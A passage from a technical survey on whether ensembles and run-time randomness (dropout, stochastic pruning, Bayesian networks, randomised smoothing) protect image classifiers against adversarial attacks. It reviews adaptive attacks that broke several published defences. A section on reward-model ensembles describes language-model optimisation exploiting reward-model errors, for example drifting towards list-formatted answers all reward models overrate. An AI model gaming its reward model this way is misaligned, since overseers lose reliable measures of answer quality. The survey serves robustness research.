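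*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) uses the same formula to study long training on repeated data. In a simplified model with as many weights as training examples, the part of the error particular to each network keeps growing during training, while the part shared by all the networks stays bounded. Averaging therefore helps overtrained networks most.

Ensembles also tend to give less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, the averaged prediction became less certain as they added networks to the ensemble, because the networks' predictions differed. This is useful for catching ordinary errors but less useful against an attacker, who can search for an input that the networks misclassify in the same way.

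### Why different seeds give different networks

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often networks gave different labels to the same CIFAR-10 images. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other.

Fort and colleagues also tried to get variety without training more networks, by sampling new ones around a single trained network. They used dropout, random directions in weight space, and Gaussian clouds fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The samples could lie far from the original in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to its predictions. They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on unfamiliar data, photographs of house numbers, and computed a divergence between the predicted probabilities.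 The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 within one run and 0.034 for the simplest Gaussian cloud.

These results weaken the idea that mini-batch noise makes one network act like a useful ensemble. In Mandt and colleagues' account, the final weights from SGD are a sample from a distribution around one minimum. Even if one network could average over that whole distribution, it would be averaging nearly identical networks.

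Networks trained from different seeds still share many errors. If two networks each classified 90% of ten-class images correctly and made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 19% of the images. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting points disagree less often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

It isn't clear whether the initial weights or the order of the data matters more. Fort and colleagues found that the initial weights produced more variety. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that in language models varying either one gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, with data order slightly ahead. Both findings may be right, since very small differences are enough to change a network's predictions. As in Chang and colleagues' repeated runs, Fort and colleagues got different predictions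 on graphics processors even with the same initial weights and batches.

### One larger network instead

An ensemble of $K$ networks takes $K$ times as much compute to train and run as one member, so it is fairer to compare it with a single network of about the same total size. For image classifiers, the evidence that the ensemble does better is mixed. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that splitting one network into several independent ones improved performance once the memory budget was large enough. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argued that a single larger network can match an ensemble.

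*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) offers a reason why ensembles and larger single networks might be equivalent. In models that combine many random features, it finds that the random variation in a single model's predictions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of features. Adding features therefore reduces this variation much as adding ensemble members does. In its tests on neural networks, ensembles also performed about as well as larger single networks with the same total number of weights.

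Ensembles look better in language models that see the same text many times. Kim and colleagues limited training to 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. They then fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss that each approach could reach:

| Approach | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| One model, ever larger | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million weights | 3.34 |
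| The same, with settings tuned for a large ensemble | 3.27 |

The first limit is extrapolated from only four model sizes, but an actual ensemble of three models already beat it. A large ensemble worked best when its members trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half its weight decay. Each member was thus more overfitted than a model tuned for use on its own, which makes sense if averaging removes much of the damage from overfitting.

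Yang and colleagues also found that averaging four models with 85 million weights each gave a loss 0.16 lower than one model with 340 million weights, when all were trained on the same 100 million tokens. The larger model was probably at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, and Kim and colleagues had found that larger models need more of it.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of language models with single models of the same total size or training compute. Most of the ensembles had higher loss than the single models, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, because disagreement between members shrank more slowly than the loss. Their fitted curves predict that ensembles will eventually have lower loss, but on ordinary text this has mostly not been observed yet.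 On specialised data such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more, some ensembles already had lower loss.

Training the members separately seems essential. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one big model, and gained only 0.02 over a single one. Averaging the weights of separately pretrained models, instead of their predictions, gave nearly random performance on benchmarks. But when they trained a single model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with 300 million weights, the size of one member.

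None of these comparisons involved an attacker. An ensemble could be more accurate on new data and still be almost as easy to fool.

### The limit on protection against an attacker

The gradient of an ensemble behaves like its error. Suppose that every member is linear near the input, and that its input gradient $u_k$ has length 1. Split each gradient into a part that all members share and a part of its own:

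$$u_k = \sqrt{\rho}\,s + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_k$$

Here $s$ and all the $v_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Any two members then have gradients with cosine similarity $\rho$. In the average gradient $\bar u$, the shared part keeps its full size while the particular parts partly cancel:

$$\|\bar u\|^2 = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

Suppose also that every member gives the right class the same lead, so that each one alone fails after a change of length $r$. The best attack on the averaged scores follows $\bar u$ and needs a change of length

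$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$ and $K = 12$, the average gradient has length 0.56, so the attacker needs a change about 1.8 times as long as against one network. More members help very little after that:

| Networks | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.25$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Infinitely many | no limit | 2.00 | 1.41 |

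The required change grows as $\sqrt{K}$ if the gradients have nothing in common. If they share any part, the required change is at most $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times the original, which is twice the original for $\rho = 0.25$.

A factor of two is small next to the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which allows changes about ten times as long as the average attack on a standard network needs. An ensemble would need about 100 members to make up a factor of ten even if their gradients were completely unrelated, and at $\rho = 0.25$ no number of members would be enough.

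The 0.25 is Zimmer and Karame's median for a surrogate and its targets, so it is only a rough guess for the members of an ensemble. Real members also differ in their leads and in the lengths of their gradients. Their gradients change direction as the input changes, and the similarity may rise or fall. The calculation gives reason to expect a modest gain, but it estimates only the order of magnitude.

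The table also assumes an $\ell_2$ budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, an attack's effect depends on the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries. If those entries look roughly Gaussian, the factors in the table stay about the same. But they can be wrong if each member relies on its own separate set of pixels. The gradients are then at right angles, which is the case where the table gives the largest gain. However, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every pixel at once, and nothing cancels when the members are averaged because no two of them use the same pixel. The sum for the ensemble therefore equals the sum for an average member, and averaging gives no gain against this attacker.

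### Twelve networks with different seeds

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the most direct early test of whether averaging removes the quirks of individual networks. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with its own seed for the initial weights, dropout masks and mini-batches, and attacked them with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when they designed the attack against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they designed it against only one member.

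Their single maxout network had misclassified 89.4% of the digits attacked in this way, so averaging twelve networks gave no visible protection, although the single network may have differed somewhat from the twelve. When the attacker had access to only one of the twelve networks, the ensemble misclassified only about three fewer digits in every hundred. FGSM is a weak attack, so a stronger one could only have made the ensemble do worse.

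The linear calculation suggests why the effect was so small. An attacker who follows the gradient of just one member needs a change

$$\frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}$$

times as long as that member alone would require, or 3.2 times for $\rho = 0.25$ and $K = 12$. An attacker who sees all the members needs 1.8 times. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM moves a digit by up to $0.25 \times 28 = 7$ in Euclidean length, and Ge and colleagues needed an average of only 2.12 against their standard MNIST network. That is a ratio of 3.3, enough for either attack. Their network had a different design and they used a more efficient attack, so this is a plausibility check and no more.

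The experiment did not test small perturbation budgets, where averaging could help noticeably because an attack that only just fools one network often fails on others. Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles give "only limited resistance" seems fair, but it rests on one dataset and one large budget.

### The same data or separate data

Zimmer and Karame attacked ensembles of three, five and seven CIFAR-10 networks, using the same transfer and query attacks as against their single networks. They averaged the members' scores before choosing a class. In one kind of ensemble, every member saw all the training images. In another, they divided the images at random, so that no two members had an image in common. At the default learning rate of 0.1, the results were:

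| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Three, same data | 95% | 0% | 37% |
| Seven, same data | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Three, separate data | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Five, separate data | 89% | 45% | 45% |
| Seven, separate data | 86% | 63% | 41% |

Averaging seven networks that differed only in their seeds gave no protection against the transfer attack. Averaging seven networks trained on separate data classified 63% of the attacked images correctly, but accuracy on clean images fell by ten points. Both kinds of ensemble resisted query attacks better than a single network did, by roughly the amount expected if the attacker had to change each image modestly more.

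Zimmer and Karame attribute the improved resistance to transfer attacks to greater variety among the members and rougher loss surfaces. The variety may matter less than it seems, because each of the seven members saw only about 5,700 images and may have learned a different function from the attacker's surrogates. A single network trained on a seventh of the data would have been a useful control. Their single networks trained at very low learning rates also resisted transfer attacks well.

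Against query attacks, the seven-member ensemble trained on separate data scored 41%, about the same as the 40% for seven networks trained on the same data. If separate data had made the ensemble harder to fool in general, it should have done better against queries too. The transfer attack probably missed weaknesses that were still there, and an attacker who trained surrogates on similarly small samples might find more of them.

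Searching for better training settings helped somewhat. The best ensemble trained on separate data had 87% clean accuracy, with 62% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 44% against query attacks. Adversarial training still did better against both attacks, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower than the ensemble's.

### Training the members to differ

Networks that differ only in their seeds are still too similar, so several groups have tried to make the ensemble members differ more. In the linear calculation, this means lowering $\rho$, which can be negative but no lower than $-1/(K-1)$, where the average gradient vanishes. This limit is $-0.5$ for three networks and only about $-0.09$ for twelve.

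An ensemble can have a vanishing gradient at the training images and still not be robust. It must give different answers for cats and dogs, so its scores have to change somewhere between a cat image and a dog image. If the scores are flat at a training image and steep a short distance away, an attack that relies on the gradient at the image fails, but a stronger attack succeeds. Training the networks to have opposed gradients can therefore produce gradient masking.

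In 2019, Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It trains the networks to agree on the right class but to spread their remaining probability over the wrong classes in different ways. However, two networks can rank the wrong classes differently and still lose confidence in the right one when the same pixels change, so ADP doesn't directly control the shared weakness that an attacker exploits.

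Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ADP and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed. Almost all of the original papers had already tried attacks adapted to the defence. The main lesson from ADP was that an attacker with a sensible loss function also needs a suitable algorithm, run for enough steps, to optimise it. Most of the thirteen defences added no robustness at all. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these ideas might still work, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

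Later methods target the shared weaknesses more directly. DVERGE (2020) builds images that look like one picture to a person but produce the internal signals of another picture in one member. It then trains the other members to label these images by their appearance, so that they stop relying on the same fragile patterns as the first. TRS (2021) penalises similar gradients and rough loss surfaces. It proves an upper bound on the chance that an attack on one member also fools another, and this bound is lowest when the members have dissimilar gradients and smooth loss surfaces.

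Smoothness can also make an ensemble easier to attack, just as it made single networks easier to attack by transfer. Making each member less sensitive to its input tends to make attacks transfer better between members, which motivated LOTOS (2024). LOTOS trains corresponding layers of different members to respond most strongly to different directions. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles by about six points against attackers without access to the weights.

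Forcing networks to differ can do more harm than good even without an attacker. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models with a penalty for agreeing with each other, and they call the penalty pointless. It made the models disagree more at every model size, but each became worse on its own, which largely cancelled the extra benefit of averaging.

### A disputed ensemble defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gets many predictions from one network. It gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and also reads predictions from the intermediate layers. A median-like rule combines the predictions so that no single overconfident one can decide the result. The paper reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial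 training. That would put it close to the best adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested the defence again later that year. They found that its random noise and method of combining predictions masked the gradients, so standard attacks followed poor directions. In their own setup, adaptive attacks reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

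Fort replied in early 2025 that a bug in the attack code allowed some changes up to 20 times larger than the stated budget. Fort reported that the defence kept some robustness once the attack stayed within that budget. Fort also noted that the successful attacks often looked to people like the class they imitated, and took this as a reason to rethink how researchers measure robustness.

The corrected evaluation gave 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, so the bug had made the first numbers too low. But the main criticism still holds, because most of the original robustness disappeared under a proper attack. An ordinary network usually scores below 10%, so averaging can have added only a little robustness. The remaining robustness on CIFAR-100 may be real, or an even better attack may remove it.

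### Ensembles of reward models

Something like an attack also occurs when developers train language models, though nobody intends harm. They first train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. They then adjust the language model to get high scores, or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high-scoring answers, including bad answers that the reward model overrates, so they find its errors much as an attacker would.

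Suppose a developer uses a reward model to pick the best-scoring of 100 equally good answers, and the model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The winning answer is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. Averaging five reward models shrinks the typical error by the same formula as before. The winner is then overrated by about 1.6 if the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.25, but still by about 2.3 if the correlation is 0.8.

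How the developer creates the five models therefore matters. They can all start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, the short final stage in which the model learns to score answers. Repeating the pretraining too takes more compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared the two methods in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than a single reward model.

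This agrees with what other researchers have found about shared training. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, models from the same pretraining run had more similar failures than models from different runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement small language models lose when they share the first part of training. With $b/T$ as the shared fraction, the lost share was approximately

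$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Two models that share the first tenth of their training disagree about 31% less than fully independent models. If they share the first half, they disagree about 63% less. Disagreement was a further two to four times lower in pairs that continued by training only small add-on matrices, a common way to save memory in fine-tuning. These measurements are for text prediction, so they support the reward-model result only indirectly.

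Developers can also use the lowest score from any member instead of the average, so that an answer scores poorly if even one reward model rates it poorly. This helps only when at least one member gives the flawed answer a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this did not always happen, even when the members were pretrained separately. For example, when they optimised for helpfulness, the language model increasingly wrote its answers as lists, and all the reward models in the ensemble tended to score these answers highly.

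## Randomness kept on when the network is used

An ensemble of separately trained networks is still a fixed function, so a white-box attacker can compute its gradient exactly. Run-time randomness is drawn again for each prediction, so the attacker computes gradients on a slightly different network from the one that makes the prediction.

The white-box attacker then has much the same problem as a transfer attacker. For two linear models, an attack on one had to be $1/c$ times the minimum length to fool the other as well, where $c$ was the cosine similarity of their weights. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derive a similar condition for a randomised network. Let the answering network give the right class a lead of $m$ over another class, and let the gradient of this lead have length $G$. An alteration of length $t$, at an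 angle $\alpha$ to the direction in which the lead falls fastest, fails if

$$t < \frac{m}{G\cos\alpha}.$$

This is exact for linear models and a first approximation for others. Randomness protects the network by widening the angle, but the attacker can narrow it again by learning the network's average behaviour.

### Dropout, pruning and noise layers

The simplest method is to leave dropout on. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) train a network with dropout as usual, then raise the dropout rate at prediction until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen as far as they will accept. They apply dropout to only one layer, close to the output.

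Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, drop weak signals more often than strong ones. In a layer with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes $r$ random draws with replacement, and picks unit $j$ each time with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

SAP sets the output of any unit it never picks to zero and scales the others to $h_j / (1 - (1-p_j)^r)$, which keeps each unit's average output at $h_j$. With outputs of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the units survive with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. When the weakest unit survives, it passes on 3.7 instead of 1. Because the strong signals mostly get through, a developer can add SAP to a finished network without retraining it.

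Liu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, add Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and at prediction. They then average the class probabilities over several draws of the noise, and find that about ten draws are enough for good accuracy on clean images. The network has to be trained with the noise, since accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20% when they added it only at prediction.

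For each prediction, a Bayesian neural network draws several sets of weights from a posterior distribution and averages their outputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Each dropout mask then acts as a draw from an approximate posterior, and the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain the model is. Any network trained with dropout can provide this estimate without further training. The draws may add little variety, though, since Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled with dropout around one trained network made very similar predictions.

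### The first reported results

The first tests of these defences suggested large gains:

| Defence | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, CIFAR-10 | Iterative, up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value | 31.0% accuracy | 76.7% accuracy |
| Random self-ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, moderate strength | 8.9% accuracy | 86.1% accuracy |
| Defensive dropout, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, with a chosen wrong label | 100% attack success | 13.9% attack success |
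| Defensive dropout, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, with a chosen wrong label | 100% attack success | 43.3% attack success |

Dhillon and colleagues had already found that SAP's accuracy fell to 50.8% under alterations built on the original network, without the pruning. A white-box attacker can always do this, so the 76.7% figure overstates SAP's accuracy under white-box attack. Dhillon and colleagues explain that gradients computed through SAP are noisier and take much more computation, which suggests gradient masking.

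Wang and colleagues likewise credit their results to the high variance of the gradients. Their attacker took gradients from randomly sampled subnetworks, and they describe no averaging over samples. Dhillon and colleagues tested dropout at prediction against attacks that did average over samples, and it added no robustness. Adding random noise to the weights or hidden signals of a trained network didn't help either.

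Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to the randomness in the random self-ensemble, but they compared defences mainly on short alterations to the images. At an average length of 0.21, the attack fooled the undefended network on over 99% of images and the defended one on about 20%. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows alterations eight times as long. When they made the attack stronger, the defended network's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 34.8%.

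### Averaging the gradient over draws

The gradient from one draw is the sum of the mean gradient $\mu$ and a random error. Let $\tau^2$ be the average squared length of this error. Averaging $K$ independent draws keeps $\mu$ and divides $\tau^2$ by $K$, so the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and $\mu$ is roughly

$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + \tau^2/K}}.$$

If the error is three times as long as $\mu$, this is 0.32 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for 100. An attacker who takes a single step with one draw therefore uses most of the budget on directions that matter only for that draw. Attacks with many steps are less affected, because each step uses a new draw and the errors partly cancel.

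Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use this averaging to attack randomised defences, and call it expectation over transformation. If $t$ is a random change that the defence makes to the input, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average output or the average loss by sampling, without knowing which random draw the defender will use.

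If the defender averages predictions, the attacker should also average the predictions first and then compute the loss. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Attacking Bayes* because averaging the losses can give a weaker attack. For example, suppose nine draws give the right class a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives it $10^{-10}$. The average loss is 2.4, which suggests the attack has succeeded, but the average probability is still 0.81, with a loss of 0.21, and the defender still gives the right answer. An attack on the average loss can keep lowering the probability in a few draws that are already wrong, which barely changes the average prediction.

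### Pruning and random resizing under stronger attacks

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that had been presented at one 2018 machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

SAP was one of the six. With ten random draws per step, the attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0% when the limit was 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues had reported 76.7% accuracy at the smaller limit, which is about four brightness levels.

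Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Dhillon and colleagues' iterative attack had also used ten draws per step. But their attack took only four steps at this budget, while Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for between 100 and 10,000. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because SAP divides each surviving output by the unit's probability of survival, and that probability is close to zero for a unit whose output is near zero.

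Another of the six defences randomly resized each ImageNet picture and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The strongest attack in the original tests used a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible.

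Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations. When they drew from the full range during the attack, accuracy fell to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, and the network gave every altered image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws, so the result is not due to luck. By the same standard, SAP's accuracy was below 10%.

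### Bayesian networks under attack

Feng and colleagues ran the published code from two papers that had reported robust accuracies of 96% to 97% on MNIST for Bayesian networks. After the code was corrected, accuracy was 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD with 40 steps. The networks' weights came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the true posterior more faithfully than the alternatives but works only for fairly small networks. Some researchers had expected Bayesian networks to be naturally robust, because averaging over many plausible sets of weights should remove the quirks of any one set.

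The errors caused accidental gradient masking and had little to do with Bayesian statistics. The code twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, and very large scores caused a numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero. It also averaged gradients where it should have averaged predictions.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and attacked them with ten draws per step. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255:

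| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Dropout left on | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference over weights | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Two of the Bayesian networks looked considerably more robust than the ordinary one under the one-step attack, but the difference almost disappeared under PGD. Tests with smaller attack budgets didn't show a significant advantage either.

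In Feng and colleagues' own MNIST tests, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.6% under PGD, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary one. This result matters most for the theory, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior better than dropout does. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) found that white-box attacks could still fool dropout networks, and thought this was probably because dropout is a crude approximation that underestimates uncertainty. If so, a better approximation should have helped, but averaging over a good posterior doesn't remove weaknesses that nearly all the plausible networks share.

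Combining Bayesian networks with adversarial training doesn't clearly help either. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) re-tested one such combination and found that its reported advantage came from testing with an attack that did not account for random gradients. Under a better attack, and compared with a better-tuned ordinary network, the Bayesian network was not significantly more robust, and it was weaker against large changes to the input.

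### Dropout uncertainty as a detector

A defender could also use randomness to detect adversarial inputs and refuse to classify them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, run an image through a dropout network $T$ times. If $\hat y_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$, their measure of uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat y_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big\|^2.$$

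$U$ is zero if every run gives the same answer, and 0.5 if half the runs are certain of one class and half of another. They expected adversarial inputs to lie away from normal data, where the subnetworks would disagree. They combined $U$ with a measure of how unusual the network's internal signals were. The resulting detector gave a randomly chosen adversarial input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 85% to 93% of the time.

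Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout part alone. It caught 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images when the attacker didn't know about it. Their first adaptive attack tried to reduce $U$ directly, but it failed on most images because the optimisation worked poorly. They then sampled many dropout networks and searched for one alteration that would make all of them give the same wrong label, since $U$ is low when the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

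The defence still made attacks harder. On CIFAR-10 the average alteration had to be about five times as long as without the defence, and on MNIST it rose from 2.05 to 3.68. Of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested, this was the only one they did not consider completely broken. It made a white-box attack about as hard as a transfer attack. But the CIFAR-10 alterations, with an average length of 1.1, were still invisible to people and shorter than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

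Smith and Gal later reported better detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using only the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between draws. Feng and colleagues found several errors in the code for that experiment too, including badly cropped comparison images. Once these were corrected, the detector did no better than chance.

In their detection tests, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50%, perfect detection 87.5% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Dropout scored 22.9% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, so the network was usually more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, although the attack was designed only to cause a wrong label. This agrees with Walter and colleagues' finding that a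 strong attack moves images into regions where the network is confidently wrong. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary is easier to detect because the draws still disagree there.

### Retrying the same input

Run-time randomness also creates a new weakness. With a fixed network, an input that fails once will always fail. With a randomised one, the attacker can send it again. If an altered image fools the network on 10% of draws, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries is

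$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88.$$

A test with one draw per image would give a robust accuracy of 90% on such images. But if the attacker needs just one success, as when trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter, only 12% of the images are still safe after 20 tries. Limiting the number of tries would help, and some attackers get only one try.

The defender can remove this luck by taking many draws for each prediction and choosing the most common answer. In a two-class problem with 25 draws per prediction, if an image is misclassified on 10% of draws, the majority is wrong about once in six million predictions. With 1,001 draws, even if the image is misclassified on 40% of them, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion predictions.

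But voting also helps the attacker. With enough draws, the defence behaves like a fixed classifier that fails on any image that fools more than half of them, so an image that fools 60% of draws succeeds almost every time. The attacker can estimate the gradient of this average behaviour, so unpredictability no longer helps the defence. Any remaining protection has to come from the average classifier being harder to fool.

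Liu and colleagues found that averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised accuracy by about eight points under weak attacks, but lowered it under strong attacks, where the alterations averaged more than 0.93 in length. They suggest that most draws were wrong at that strength, while a single draw could still be right by chance.

### How many draws each side takes

Däubener and Fischer separately varied the number of random draws used by the attacker and the defender. For every kind of randomised network they tested, accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws. This matches the cosine formula, because more draws bring the attack direction closer to the mean gradient.

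The number of draws at prediction made little difference to average accuracy under attack. For a CIFAR-10 network that dropped 60% of the units in its dropout layers, going from one draw to 100 raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%, while accuracy under attack went from 47.2% to 47.0%.

In the linear approximation, an alteration $\delta$ lowers the right class's lead by $\mu \cdot \delta$ on average, where $\mu$ is now the mean direction in which the lead falls. This average doesn't depend on how many draws the defender takes. More draws bring the answering network closer to the average one that the attacker has studied, which helps the attacker by shrinking the angle $\alpha$. But averaging also cancels the random part of the answering network's gradient, so $G$ shrinks too, and the two effects offset each other.

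More draws did make the results more consistent. When Däubener and Fischer repeated each measurement ten times, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was 0.70 points with one draw and 0.20 with 100. This matters when an attacker can retry, because the outcome of each attempt depends less on luck.

They conclude that the attacker can never fully overcome the randomness, because the network making the prediction remains random however many draws the attack uses. The prediction does remain random when it uses a finite number of draws, but that randomness can help the attacker as well as the defender. The 47% also doesn't show strong robustness, because it comes from a one-step attack whose perturbations have a maximum length of 0.3, about a sixth of what a budget of 8/255 allows.

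### Randomised smoothing

Run-time randomness can provide a proof of robustness if the defender adds the right noise and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ chooses most often:

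$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class, with $p > 1/2$. Then no alteration with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, it gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $R = 0.64$.

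The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed $p$:

1. The attacker adds an alteration $\delta$, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images from $x$ to $x + \delta$.
2. Of all classifiers that choose the top class with probability $p$ around $x$, the worst one around $x + \delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.
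3. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$.
4. This stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the top class still wins the vote.

In the example, an alteration of length 0.3 can reduce the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 0.5. The formula gives the best possible guarantee from $p$ alone, because for any alteration longer than it allows, some base classifier with the same $p$ would give a different answer.

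The result fits the earlier finding that resisting noise is much easier than resisting an attacker. On a typical ImageNet photograph, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 194. A classifier that labels the noisy photograph correctly 90% of the time gets a guarantee against deliberate changes of length up to 0.64, which is about 300 times shorter.

The defender estimates $p$ by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives a radius of 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.9 with 100,000. Large radii therefore require many runs of the network, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

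### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee says that the answer won't change, but the answer may be wrong to begin with. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as stated. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
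|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
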